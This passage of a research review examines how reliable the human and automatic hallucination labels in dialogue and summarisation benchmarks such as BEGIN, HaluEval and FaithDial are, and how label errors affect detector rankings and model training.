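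The effect works in the other direction when targets are common. When 90% of the images showed cancerous cells, students raised more false alarms. If the same happens in reading, judges would tend to flag too much in the original Wizard of Wikipedia replies, most of which are hallucinated, and too little in the output of a good model. The effect may be weak for obvious errors. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rarer targets, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. Judges would probably notice a reply that invents a career in nursing, however rare such replies were, but they might miss a wrong date.

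### Belief and confident wording

Judges may also accept a claim that the source doesn't support because they believe it is true. Someone who knows that Justin Timberlake is in *The Social Network* might accept a reply that mentions him, even if the source does not. The trained judges who accepted the name John Mayer in the study by Rashkin and colleagues may have made a similar mistake.

*In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a study of crowd fact-checking, investigates whether workers' education, political leaning and cognitive biases affect how accurately they judge the truth of political statements. Its results may not carry over to faithfulness annotation, because fact-checkers are allowed to use what they already know, while judges of faithfulness have to set it aside. A direct test of whether judges' beliefs interfere would use pairs of replies that differ in one unsupported detail, true in one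 reply and false in the other. Both replies would count as hallucinated, so passing the true version more often would be evidence of interference.

There is better evidence that confident wording makes people less critical. Hosking and colleagues instructed language models to write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively and persuasively. Crowd workers then marked errors in the texts without seeing these instructions. They undercounted factual errors and misrepresentations more in the assertive texts than in the cautious ones. The workers found more factual errors in the cautious texts than in texts written without special instructions, but the researchers found fewer, partly because the cautious texts tended to be shorter and made fewer claims.

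The researchers labelled the comparison texts knowing what they hoped to test, and they had to leave out refusals, which the cautious instructions made much more common. Still, the reversal is hard to explain if workers were checking only the facts; they seem to have treated hesitation as a sign of error.

First impressions can have a similar effect. Hosking and colleagues included deliberately mismatched texts, and workers reported more factual errors in them as well as irrelevance, even though the instructions asked them to judge factual accuracy independently of the request. The researchers suspect that workers form an overall opinion of a text and let it influence their answers to specific questions. If so, a warm and fluent reply like the one about surfing might lead a judge to overlook what the writer made up.

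Asking judges for one overall rating makes the problem worse. When a separate group of workers rated the quality of 900 texts from 1 to 5, refusals of reasonable requests lowered the ratings most. Factual errors and misrepresentations had much less influence, so a model can score well on quality even if it often departs from its source.

### Averaging over the whole text

A judge may notice an unsupported claim and still accept the text because the rest is fine. Under the usual strict rule, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. If supported sentences score 1 and unsupported ones score 0, the summary's label should equal the lowest score. With two supported sentences and one unsupported, the lowest score is 0, but the mean is 0.67, which a lenient judge might round up to "faithful".

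Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, used four collections of summaries to test whether the minimum or the mean of a summary's sentence scores better matches its label. They had five language models score each sentence separately, then calculated how strongly each model's minimum and mean scores correlated with the summary labels. They called a summary "suspicious" if it was labelled "faithful" but all five models found at least one unsupported sentence in it. They read up to 25 suspicious summaries per collection and checked the sentences that all five models had flagged.

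| Collection | Correlation with minimum | Correlation with mean | Models for which the mean did better | "Faithful" summaries that were suspicious | Flagged sentences that were unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 0.20 to 0.39 | 0.21 to 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 0.07 to 0.19 | 0.17 to 0.24 | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 0.15 to 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
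| HaluEval | 0.14 to 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.47 | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that human labels behave more like the mean than the minimum. The clearest result is for HaluEval, where the 20,000 summaries make the correlations very precise, but people did not label those summaries. To build *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) took existing news summaries, treated them as correct, and had ChatGPT write two false versions of each and choose the more plausible one. HaluEval's knowledge-grounded dialogue examples were labelled in the same automatic way. Human annotators labelled only a separate set of 5,000 answers to general requests.

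Zhang and colleagues describe this construction in an appendix but count the labels as human in their main results. Many of the errors they found in HaluEval's "faithful" summaries were leftovers from web pages, such as links to other articles. Li and colleagues had assumed that the original summaries were correct, so no judge had checked them.

The HaluEval results also show a weakness in the test, because the mean did better than the minimum there even though no judge had averaged anything. The proof behind the test rules out this pattern only for a judge who applies the strict rule perfectly, and only if the models are accurate enough. A judge who misses errors can also produce it. Suppose that summaries have four sentences, that 80% of sentences are supported, and that a judge applies the strict rule but overlooks 70% of the unsupported sentences at random. Even with perfect scores for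 the individual sentences, the judge's labels would correlate at 0.48 with the mean and 0.44 with the minimum. That difference is about as large as some of those in the table.

The mean also did better for all five models on AggreFact-Other, but this collection has a different problem. About 90% of its examples come from ExpertQA and RAGTruth, whose annotators assessed individual claims or marked specific passages, so many of the labels may not reflect an overall impression of the text. The researchers also found that 54% of the sentences in a sample from the collection were too fragmentary or unclear to judge.

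The test is valid on AggreFact-CNN only if a model misjudges fewer than 17.5% of sentences, and it is uncertain whether the five models met this condition. Their estimated error rates were 12% to 16%, but the estimates came from only 25 summaries, and all five 95% intervals extended to 22% or higher. A small difference between the two correlations also does not rule out averaging. In a simulation for DiverSumm, the correlations were equal even when judges averaged on 40% of the summaries.

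The manual review supports the claim that labels are wrong more strongly than the claim that judges average. Outside HaluEval, reviewers confirmed that 37 of the 51 flagged sentences were unsupported. They did not see the models' answers, but they had to label only the flagged sentences, so they could tell which ones the models had flagged. The review also can't show whether the original annotators missed these errors or noticed and excused them.

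An additional analysis is more relevant to dialogue because it examined single sentences, which are closer in length to a reply. The sentences came from two other collections of summaries with human labels, TofuEval and MSumBench. A language model split each sentence into an average of about five claims, and the five models checked each claim. The mean of the claim scores matched the human label better than the minimum in all ten comparisons, by 0.11 to 0.16 for TofuEval and 0.03 to 0.10 for MSumBench. In one case, annotators had accepted a sentence about a council resolution even though its number was wrong.

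However, the reviewers confirmed an error in only 9 of the 20 suspicious sentences they checked, so the models were often too strict. These false alarms distort the minimum much more than the mean. If a model wrongly flagged 10% of supported claims, about 40% of fully supported sentences with five claims would get a minimum of 0, and the minimum would match even a perfect judge's labels poorly.

If dialogue judges do average, they should miss partial hallucinations more often than full ones. This would especially affect Wizard of Wikipedia, because most of its hallucinated replies are only partly hallucinated. The crowd workers in the 2022 audit were somewhat protected from averaging because their first question was about unsupported content. They flagged more replies than the students did, so averaging can't have been their main fault.

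### Workers who use language models

Some workers no longer do all the work themselves. The rates below come from written answers, because copied text is easier to detect than copied labels.

| When and where | Task | Estimated share using a language model |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, Mechanical Turk | Summarising medical abstracts | 33% to 46% |
| July 2023, Prolific | Summarising scientific abstracts | 33% to 35% |
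| July and August 2025, Prolific | Five-minute survey | 8% |
| July and August 2025, Mechanical Turk | The same survey | 84% |

The 2023 figures are from *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) and *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023). Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, measured the 2025 rates with about 50 people on each platform. They counted people who repeatedly copied and pasted text suspiciously or admitted using AI. The method could misclassify individuals, but the gap between the platforms is far too large to be due to chance. The lower 2025 figure for Prolific doesn't prove that use there has fallen, because the 2023 task, summarising an abstract, invites more help from a language model than the 2025 survey, which asked for opinions about drones.

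Disabling copying and pasting did not restore careful work. When Xu and Malkin tried it with another group on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% may still have used a language model, and 29.4% gave very poor answers, such as "yes" to a question that called for an explanation.

Workers who use a model for writing may not use one for choosing labels. In the survey, only 67% of workers suspected of using a model correctly answered a multiple-choice question about a paragraph they had just read, compared with 91% of the others. The three current chatbots that Xu and Malkin tried all answered it correctly, so many of the suspected users probably chose an answer themselves without reading carefully. The same carelessness could affect a faithfulness task that asks only for a label, and it would be harder to detect because there would be no pasted text.

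If workers do copy their labels from a model, they may appear more reliable than they are. Suppose no worker reads the replies, 84% copy from the same model, and the rest guess, choosing each label as often as the model does. Two workers would both copy about 70% of the time (0.84²) and otherwise agree only by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.70. That is about as high as the agreement among BEGIN's trained annotators.

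This problem mostly doesn't affect the best-known dialogue benchmarks or the 2022 audit, because their annotators finished before ChatGPT appeared. Newer labels require more caution, even if the model is a better judge than the worker, because researchers use human labels to measure how well language models detect hallucinations. A model will look accurate if it agrees with labels that workers copied from a similar model.

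Tools for detecting machine-written text don't work on multiple-choice labels. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes checking whether a worker's labels match other workers' labels more closely than a language model's labels would predict. Workers who all copied from that model would get no credit for agreeing with one another.

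## How many hallucination labels are wrong?

In the main audit of BEGIN, a benchmark of model-written dialogue replies, Nahum and colleagues re-examined 160 labels and found 34 (21.2%) to be wrong. They took BEGIN from *TRUE* (2022), which puts 11 datasets into one format. Each example has a source, a second text to check against it, and a label marking whether the second text is factually consistent with the source. The researchers drew 160 examples at random from each of four datasets: BEGIN for dialogue, MNBM for news summaries, VitaminC for claims about Wikipedia, and PAWS for paraphrases.

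The researchers used two language models, GPT-4 and PaLM2, to estimate the probability that each example was consistent, using four differently worded prompts. They averaged the eight probabilities and labeled the example "consistent" if the average was above 0.5. They kept the original label if it matched this one. Otherwise, two experts judged the text independently, without seeing either label, and then discussed any disagreements. Their decision became the corrected label.

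| Dataset | Labels disputed, out of 160 | Labels overturned | Share overturned | Estimated floor for the full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEGIN | 55 (34.4%) | 34 | 21.2% | 15.8% |
| MNBM | 63 (39.4%) | 27 | 16.9% | 11.6% |
| VitaminC | 28 (17.5%) | 13 | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| PAWS | 36 (22.5%) | 10 | 6.2% | 3.0% |

In BEGIN, the experts agreed with the models' label in 34 of the 55 disputes and with the original label in the other 21. In PAWS, they agreed with the models' label in only 10 of 36, so a dispute alone is weak evidence that the original label is wrong.

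The floor is the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. For BEGIN, the upper end is about 28%. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for mistakes in the checking, which could arise in two places.

Nobody re-examined the 105 BEGIN labels that the models agreed with. Some of them could also be wrong, because a model and a human annotator can make the same mistake, such as accepting a true fact that isn't in the source. If 5% of them were wrong, there would be about five more errors and the error rate would be 24%.

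The other is the experts' own judgment. Both experts co-wrote the paper, but they couldn't side with the models because they didn't know what the models had answered. Across the four datasets, they agreed on 75.7% of examples before discussion and 93.2% afterwards. These figures are for 222 examples, 40 more than the number of disputed labels implied by the paper's percentages, so they may cover some other examples too. The experts would have disagreed on 54 of the 222 at first and then settled 39 of those. A different pair of experts might have settled some of them the other way.

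### Which labels did the audit test?

BEGIN has two versions, and the audit probably tested the first, from 2021. *TRUE* cites that version, and its copy of BEGIN has 836 examples with categories from the 2021 scheme, such as off-topic replies. The floor of 15.8% also fits a dataset of that size, since the same calculation for many thousands of examples gives about 15.2%. However, Nahum and colleagues cite the 2022 paper and describe the original annotators as three people who had trained in two pilot studies and decided labels by majority vote.

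The description of the annotators and the agreement figure quoted with it may therefore belong to the later version, so it is unclear who made the 34 errors. Those errors are not good evidence against the trained annotators of the 2022 version, and they don't measure the accuracy of an open crowd.

Some of the 34 may not be errors under BEGIN's own rules. *TRUE* counts only sentences that the source entails as consistent, so it groups generic sentences with hallucinated ones as inconsistent. Yet its general definition of consistency ignores opinions and chit-chat. Someone applying that definition might well label a vague remark consistent, because it conflicts with nothing in the source. The corrected label would then reflect a change of definition, not a mistake by the original annotator. The original category of each overturned label would show how often this happened, but the paper reports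 only the two-way labels.

### Missed hallucinations or false alarms?

In the one BEGIN error that Nahum and colleagues print, the original annotators labelled a consistent sentence "inconsistent". The source describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic Party's nominee for president in 2016, and the sentence to check is "She is the nominee in 2016." The models put the probability of "consistent" at 98%, and the experts agreed. The annotators may have objected to the unexplained "she", since the 2021 version of BEGIN split replies into sentences and labelled each one separately.

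Across all four datasets, about 49 of the 84 overturned labels (58%) were false alarms, and the other 35 were missed errors. False alarms had more opportunity to occur because most of the original labels were "inconsistent". The paper's figures imply about 405 "inconsistent" labels, 12% of them wrong, and 235 "consistent" labels, 15% of them wrong. That difference is small enough to be due to chance, so the original annotators were not clearly too strict or too lenient.

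There is no breakdown of errors into false alarms and missed hallucinations for BEGIN alone. In the copy of BEGIN in *TRUE*, 33.7% of sentences are labelled consistent. With the errors corrected, that share would be about 55% if every error were a false alarm, but about 12% if every error were a missed hallucination.

One result hints that false alarms may be common. *TRUE* tested 12 automatic measures of consistency, scoring them by ROC AUC, the probability that a measure ranks a random consistent text above a random inconsistent one. A measure that only counts shared words scored 86.4% on BEGIN, ahead of a large model trained to recognise entailment (82.6%). The word-counting measure did not reach 80% on any other dataset. The paper attributes this to an unusually large difference in wording, as BEGIN's supported sentences repeat far more of the source than its unsupported ones. The chatbots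 may have copied the source when they were faithful, but annotators who looked for matching words would produce the same pattern, and they would wrongly reject some faithful paraphrases.

### Crowd workers, experts and models

To compare kinds of judges, Nahum and colleagues also had Mechanical Turk workers label 100 examples from each dataset, with three workers per example. Workers needed only 50 approved tasks and a 97% approval rate. They had to explain each answer in writing, and the researchers disabled copying and pasting to discourage chatbot use. The researchers rejected 1,163 of the 2,363 submissions, often because the explanation was meaningless or contradicted the label. The agreement figures below come from the accepted submissions.

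| Judges | Examples | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open crowd | 400 | 60.5% | 0.07 |
| Two experts, before discussion | 222 | 75.7% | 0.49 |
| Two experts, after discussion | 222 | 93.2% | 0.85 |
| GPT-4 under four prompts | 640 | 85.3% | 0.71 |
| PaLM2 under four prompts | 640 | 87.7% | 0.75 |
| Four different models | 640 | 77.5% | 0.52 |

A kappa of 0.07 with 60.5% raw agreement means about 57% agreement was expected by chance. The workers agreed only slightly more often than that, and on the disputed examples their kappa was almost zero.

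Nahum and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 and PaLM2 come close to expert-level agreement, but their expert figure of 0.85 measures agreement between two people who had just discussed their differences. The figures for GPT-4 and PaLM2 measure how consistently each model answered the same question four times. The fairest comparison between separate judges is 0.49 for the experts before discussion and 0.52 for four different models. Even this comparison puts the experts at a disadvantage, because their examples were more difficult.

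The crowd's errors were mostly inconsistent texts accepted as consistent. A majority of workers accepted 75.8% of the texts, but only about 39% were consistent under the corrected labels. Of the texts that all three workers accepted, 37.9% were inconsistent under both the original and the corrected labels. These workers resemble the "trusting" judges in the earlier invented example. However, only a quarter of the examples were dialogue, and the paper doesn't report the crowd's results for those separately.

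Workers who labelled more examples were more accurate. They may have improved with practice, or careful workers may have stayed longer.

The experts also missed errors when they worked alone. Of the verdicts they changed during discussion, 69.3% went from consistent to inconsistent, typically because one expert had noticed a problem the other had overlooked.

A second test avoids one weakness of the main audit because it used texts that experts had already rated. These came from SummEval, a set of news summaries that five crowd workers and three experts had scored from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including consistency with the source. When the models' score differed from the crowd's by more than one point, the experts' score was usually closer to the models'. The SummEval workers had passed a stricter entry requirement and agreed with each other moderately well (alpha 0.50), yet their scores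 barely correlated with the experts'.

### What happens to the rankings

Wrong labels in a test set can make worse models score higher than better ones. Nahum and colleagues ranked nine models by ROC AUC on all 640 examples, first using the original labels and then the corrected ones.

| Model | Rank, original labels | Rank, corrected labels | ROC AUC, original | ROC AUC, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
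| GPT-4 | 3 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| DeBERTa-v3 with earlier entailment training | 1 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| PaLM2 | 6 | 3 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 4 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 5 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3 | 7 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 8 | 7 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 2 | 8 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Mistral v0.2 | 9 | 9 | 0.73 | 0.82 |

The two DeBERTa models are much smaller than the other seven, and the researchers had trained only these two on other examples from the same four datasets, with the original labels. Nahum and colleagues suggest that the DeBERTa models learned the annotators' errors along with the task. Experts judged 58% of the examples whose labels they overturned to be consistent, but DeBERTa-v3 classified only 36% of the overturned examples as consistent, about the same share as in the rest of the data.

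This explanation is plausible, but the method also favours GPT-4 and PaLM2. Experts reviewed a label only when the two models' combined prediction differed from it, so every correction turned one of the pair's errors into a correct answer. The combined predictions matched 458 of the 640 labels (72%) before the corrections and 542 (85%) after, and that number could not have fallen whatever the experts decided. If DeBERTa-v3's prediction had differed from a label but the pair's had not, nobody would have checked the label.

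GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral gained about as much, even though they were not used to choose which labels to review. This suggests that the original labels understated how well such models perform, although language models tend to make similar mistakes and would share some of the advantage. DeBERTa-v3's fall from second to eighth is less certain. Its score dropped by only 0.04, and it lost six places mainly because the other models' scores rose. Checking all 640 labels would show how much of that rise is real.

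The same problem affects an experiment on training data. When the researchers reversed training labels that GPT-4 and PaLM2 contradicted with high confidence, the DeBERTa models scored up to 4% higher, while reversing the same number at random did not help. But the researchers measured this gain on test labels corrected with the help of the same two models, so some of it could come from the DeBERTa models learning to match GPT-4's and PaLM2's labels.

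### Other audits that include dialogue

A smaller re-annotation found as much disagreement with the original labels as expected from these results, but almost all of it was in the opposite direction. In *VISTA*, Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025) had three linguistics undergraduates check 227 replies from four dialogue benchmarks. Forty replies came from BEGIN, and the rest came from FaithDial, the AIS data of Rashkin and colleagues, and FADE, a set of GPT-2 replies based on a database of facts.

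A language model first split each reply into separate claims, about four on average. The students could correct this list before labelling each claim as verifiable, contradicted, lacking evidence, subjective or an admission of ignorance. They agreed well with one another (alpha 0.83). Their verdicts differed from the original labels on 60 replies (26.4%). In 52 of these, the students found something unverifiable in a reply that the benchmark counted as verifiable. In the other 8, the benchmark counted the reply as unverifiable and the students did not.

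Some definitions of hallucination would exclude 18 of the 52 replies, where the only problem was a subjective or uncertain statement, such as an opinion. The other 34 contained claims that the source contradicted or didn't support. Without the 18, the disagreement falls to about 19% of replies.

Lewis and colleagues' 26.4% is not an error rate for the four benchmarks. They chose 40 of the 140 conversations because a model had detected contradictions or admissions of ignorance in them, and no third party decided whether the students or the original annotators were right. The figure is therefore more comparable to the 34.4% of BEGIN labels that the models disputed than to the 21.2% that experts overturned.

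The checking method may explain why this audit found mostly missed hallucinations. An annotator who checks a reply as four separate claims has four chances to find a fault. Lewis and colleagues say that splitting replies may have made their annotators look more carefully, and that differences in the instructions could also have played a part. The same students could label some replies whole and others claim by claim to measure how much the splitting mattered.

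A third audit, *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025), sampled 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking datasets, including all 11 in the widely used collection LLM-AggreFact. Two of the 11 contain statements from summaries of media interviews and meetings. These statements are checked against the dialogue, so the task differs from judging a chatbot's reply.

The researchers used four language models to find doubtful labels and three others to screen the reasoning of the first four. Two researchers then inspected each of the remaining 344 examples by hand. They judged 117 labels wrong and 159 examples ambiguous, and attributed the other 68 disputes to model error. Wrong labels made up 6.7% of the full sample and ambiguous examples 9.1%.

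The 21.2% for BEGIN may include ambiguous cases as well as clear mistakes, because Nahum and colleagues had only two labels to choose from. In one of the ambiguous examples, the label depends on whether a reader knows that "Red Devils" and "United" both mean Manchester United. An expert who had to answer yes or no might overturn an annotator's label in such a case even if the annotator hadn't clearly made a mistake.

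The lower error rate of 6.7% may also be partly due to the choice of examples. Before checking any labels, Seo and colleagues removed about 42% of the statements because a model could not identify what they referred to from the text alone. That filter would probably have removed the statement "She is the nominee in 2016."

False alarms were the more common error, as in the pooled results from Nahum and colleagues. Each of the two sets of conversation summaries started with 50 supported and 50 unsupported statements. The researchers removed 13 ambiguous examples from one set and 11 from the other, yet each set had 56 supported statements after the corrections. At least six statements in each set must therefore have changed from unsupported to supported. By the same reasoning, at least 70 or so of all 117 corrections went in that direction.

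The rankings changed here too. MiniCheck, a small model built for fact-checking, fell from second to fifth of nine, while OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. Seo and colleagues did not rank the four models that had flagged the labels, which removes the most direct form of the bias described above. Some bias may remain, since OpenAI also made two of those four models. MiniCheck's drop also reflects the removal of ambiguous examples, on which it had matched the original labels much more often than o1 had.

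Researchers often accept hallucination labels without checking them. *Verify with Caution* (2025), a study of the flaws in automatic factuality measures, assumes that the human labels in LLM-AggreFact are highly accurate and leaves testing that assumption to later work.

### Labels that people did not assign

HaluEval's dialogue part has 20,000 examples, half labelled as hallucinated, but no published audit seems to have re-annotated a sample. Lewis and colleagues left HaluEval out of their study because its evidence was inconsistently formatted and its guidelines did not clearly separate subjective statements from factual ones.

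A language model wrote the hallucinated replies on request, so the labels record what it was asked to do. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) point out that the model may fail to hallucinate, which leaves a faithful text labelled as hallucinated, and that a text the builders assumed to be correct may contain a hallucination. They don't estimate how often either happens.

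High scores on HaluEval do not show that its labels are right. A detector that Chen and colleagues trained on HaluEval reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 99.6%. On two benchmarks with naturally occurring hallucinations, the scores were only 66% to 69%. Hallucinations written on request differ in style from other text, and a detector can learn to recognise that style. It would then agree with the label even when the source supports the reply and the label is therefore wrong.

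Using a language model as the judge has other problems. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compared several automatic labelling methods with human labels on 900 answers to general-knowledge questions. The automatic methods agreed with a human annotator much less than two humans agreed with each other. Methods that came close to measuring strict faithfulness mostly raised false alarms, because the human annotators judged factual correctness.

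*HalluDial*, by Luo, Shen and colleagues (2024), is probably the largest dialogue dataset with automatic labels. It has 146,856 replies based on FaithDial conversations. GPT-4 labelled 91,785 replies from five other models and marked 21,706 of them as hallucinated. It also wrote 36,714 hallucinated replies on request. The rest are FaithDial's own replies, which the researchers counted as free of hallucination.

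Luo and colleagues later tested several models on part of this set, including the version of GPT-4 that had produced the labels. It matched only 79.5% of them. The prompts differed, and when GPT-4 assigned the original labels it could also see a reply known to be faithful, which may have made those labels more accurate. People would still have to check the replies where GPT-4's two answers conflict to find out which answer was wrong.

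## What do models learn from these replies, and did rewriting them help?

Most models trained on the original human replies hallucinate about as often as the writers did, or more often. Training on FaithDial's rewritten replies cut the rate by more than half in the main human evaluation. However, the automatic measure built from the same data shows a much larger improvement than people found. Models trained on the rewritten replies also often fail to answer the question.

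### Models trained on the original replies

In the second half of their 2022 audit, Dziri and colleagues trained three language models on each of the three benchmarks. GPT-2 received the source and the conversation as one continuous text. DoHA processed the two separately, to make better use of the source. CTRL was GPT-2 with added control codes that steer it towards objective wording and supported content. The two linguistics students who had labelled the human replies then labelled about 200 replies from each model on each benchmark. These are the results for Wizard of Wikipedia, in per cent:

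| | Full hallucination | Partial hallucination | Both together | Faithful | Uncooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 19.7 | 42.3 | 62.0 | 24.1 | 8.5 |
| GPT-2 | 66.0 | 15.2 | 81.2 | 11.7 | 3.6 |
| DoHA | 39.6 | 28.9 | 68.5 | 12.7 | 7.1 |
| CTRL | 31.0 | 5.0 | 36.0 | 19.5 | 42.0 |

GPT-2's overall hallucination rate was 19 points above the writers'. Dziri and colleagues describe this as an increase in full hallucination, but their table shows that full hallucination rose by 46 points and partial hallucination fell by 27.

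GPT-2 therefore did more than exaggerate the writers' habits. It picked up their chattiness but used the source much less often. The writers used something from the source in 75% of their replies, usually with additions of their own, while GPT-2 used something from it in only about 30%.

The other models give less support to the idea that training amplifies hallucination. GPT-2's hallucination rate was about 15 points above the writers' on both CMU-DoG and Topical-Chat. DoHA's was clearly higher than the writers' only on Topical-Chat (78.0% against 63.9%), and its increases of about 6 points on the other two benchmarks are within sampling error. CTRL roughly matched the writers on CMU-DoG and Topical-Chat. People and models also answered different messages, because the human replies came from the training sets and the model replies from test conversations.

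On Wizard of Wikipedia, CTRL's hallucination rate fell to 36.0%, but another 42.0% of its replies were uncooperative. Most of these copied all or much of the source without adapting it to the conversation. Only 19.5% of CTRL's replies were both faithful and cooperative, compared with 24.1% of the writers' replies.

Dziri and colleagues suggest four reasons why models might hallucinate more than their training data, but did not test them. A model is trained to continue correct human text, but when it writes a reply it continues its own words, so one mistake can lead to another. The usual training method also makes it give some probability to every human reply, even the odd ones. It may carry over habits from the internet text it was trained on earlier. Finally, developers often have models pick words partly at random, which can make a reply less well supported.

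Later evidence supports the last explanation. In *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models*, an automatic judge rated 86.9% of Llama-2-7B's replies on FaithDial as faithful when the model always chose the most probable word. With two common methods of random choice, the share fell to 79.7% and 75.3%. The audit used the first of these methods at a less random setting, so randomness probably explains only part of GPT-2's result. Randomness also made almost no difference for Qwen-2.5-14B, a newer and larger model.

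### Conv-FEVER and the assumption that writers were faithful

Before the audit, Santhanam and colleagues had trained their detector of inconsistent replies on a dataset they called Conv-FEVER. Besides the 68,957 human replies that they assumed were consistent, it contains inconsistent examples that they made automatically:

- In 137,914 examples, they paired a conversation with a reply or a source from a different one.
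- In 107,845, they negated the reply or the source, for instance by changing "were" to "weren't".
- In 73,178, they swapped a name or date for another. In one source about the internet, restrictions on commercial traffic end in 1971 instead of 1995.

The detector was a version of the language model BERT first trained to check claims against Wikipedia. On the 584 chatbot replies from the in-house annotators, it accepted 99.8% of the consistent replies but caught only 4.6% of the inconsistent ones. The paper reports 82 inconsistent replies in this test set, but its published percentages fit 129, of which the detector caught 6.

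The assumption about the writers could explain the low figure. If the students' 62% holds for these replies, about 43,000 of the "consistent" examples were hallucinated by the audit's standard, though fewer would count as hallucinated under Santhanam and colleagues' more lenient definition.

But the artificial errors could also explain it. The detector might have missed a chatbot's invented details even if every human reply in its training data had been faithful.

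Comparisons with other detectors are inconclusive. FactCC, which was trained on similar artificial errors in news summaries, caught 41.1% of the inconsistent replies. This suggests that training on artificial errors does not always make a detector almost useless, but FactCC's training texts also differed from the Conv-FEVER detector's. Four models trained on general data about whether one text supports another caught between 85% and 93% of the inconsistent replies, but they also rejected about half of the consistent ones. Some of the difference between detectors therefore comes from how readily each one flags a reply, and a lower threshold for flagging might have improved the Conv-FEVER detector's score.

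A fair test would train the same detector twice with the same inconsistent examples, once adding the original human replies and once adding replies that careful judges had confirmed as faithful.

### How workers rewrote the replies

For FaithDial, Dziri and colleagues had workers repair the original conversations instead of writing new ones. Editing was faster, and it produced hallucinated and faithful versions of the same reply. After labelling a reply, workers followed different rules for each type of problem:

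1. In a hallucinated reply, they replaced the unsupported content with information from the source. If the source could not answer the question, the reply had to admit this and then offer something that the source did contain.
2. They added information from the source to a generic reply.
3. They rewrote an uncooperative reply to fit the conversation, keeping it faithful.
4. If the other speaker's next message no longer made sense, they edited that as well.

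In the surfing conversation, the other speaker originally next asked where the wizard liked to surf. Once the wizard had become a bot that could not surf, a worker changed this to a question about waves outside the ocean. The bot could answer that question from the next source sentence, which mentions lakes and rivers.

Workers changed 84.7% of the wizard's replies and 28.1% of the other speaker's messages. They were not allowed to copy segments of the source, and automatic checks enforced this. The rewritten replies share about as many words with the source as the originals do but contain far fewer long copied passages.

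Replies were harder to repair when the source sentence did not answer what the other speaker had asked. This happened often, because the original writers had chosen each source sentence to suit their own reply. The linguist who examined 400 rewritten replies from 45 dialogues found that 48% of the dialogues contained a message the source could not answer. FaithDial therefore trains models on many replies in which the bot says it doesn't know and then presents the source anyway.

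To check the result, three new crowd workers judged 500 edited replies and, by majority vote, found 94.4% of them faithful. Sampling error alone gives a range of 92% to 96%. The workers who did the editing had labelled only 20.9% of the original replies as faithful, so the improvement is too large for a few lenient judgments to explain. The exact figure of 94.4% is less certain, because the judges may have missed the same kinds of error.

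### What training on the new replies changed

Dziri and colleagues trained versions of T5, another language model, on the original replies and on the rewritten ones in FaithDial. Three crowd workers then judged 200 replies from each version. They found hallucinations in 55.8% of replies from the version trained on the original data and 23.2% of replies from the version trained on FaithDial, a difference of 33 percentage points (95% range about 24 to 42). FaithDial has only about a third as much training data, so the improvement did not come from having more examples.

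The test conversations were also from FaithDial, which gave an advantage to models trained in its style. Dziri and colleagues then compared models on the other benchmarks' own test conversations. On the original Wizard of Wikipedia conversations, the hallucination rate was 48.0% for T5 trained on the original replies and 24.2% for T5 trained on FaithDial. Training on FaithDial also gave lower rates than training on the benchmark itself for Topical-Chat (41.0% against 71.4%) and CMU-DoG (48.4% against 68.4%).

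On the FaithDial test, workers rated faithful replies from the FaithDial-trained model as more engaging (2.33 out of 4, against 1.72) and more cooperative (3.63 against 2.97). On Topical-Chat and CMU-DoG, however, its replies were less cooperative than replies from models trained on those benchmarks.

The validation check found hallucination in only 5.6% of the rewritten replies, but T5 trained on them still hallucinated about four times as often. The ratio is approximate because the two evaluations used different instructions. Still, it suggests that much of the hallucination came from the original replies and some came from the models.

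### The critic and the human judges

Dziri and colleagues also used the workers' labels to train an automatic critic that classifies replies as faithful or hallucinated. They trained it on 14,000 original replies labelled as hallucinated and 20,000 faithful examples, which included both original replies labelled as faithful and the newly edited ones. Conv-FEVER had counted the writers' replies as consistent without checking them, so many of its consistent examples are probably hallucinated examples in the critic's training data.

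The table compares the share of replies that the critic flagged with the share that people judged to be hallucinated. "Contrastive" training teaches a model to distinguish faithful replies from hallucinated ones, and "truncated" training leaves out the examples that the model fits worst.

| Version of T5 | Training data | Flagged by critic | Hallucinated, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Original | 46.5% | 55.8% |
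| With control codes | Original | 45.2% | 44.2% |
| Truncated | Original | 41.4% | 42.5% |
| Standard | FaithDial | 4.3% | 23.2% |
| With control codes | FaithDial | 5.7% | 20.8% |
| Truncated | FaithDial | 4.0% | 24.2% |
| Standard | Original, then FaithDial | 2.0% | 20.9% |
| Contrastive | FaithDial | 1.4% | 19.9% |

The critic's hallucination rate was within 10 points of the human judges' rate for every model trained only on the original replies, but 15 to 20 points too low for every model trained on FaithDial. The critic flagged 1.4% of the best model's replies, while people found hallucinations in 19.9%. If the 200 replies that people judged are typical, the critic missed at least 93% of that model's hallucinated replies.

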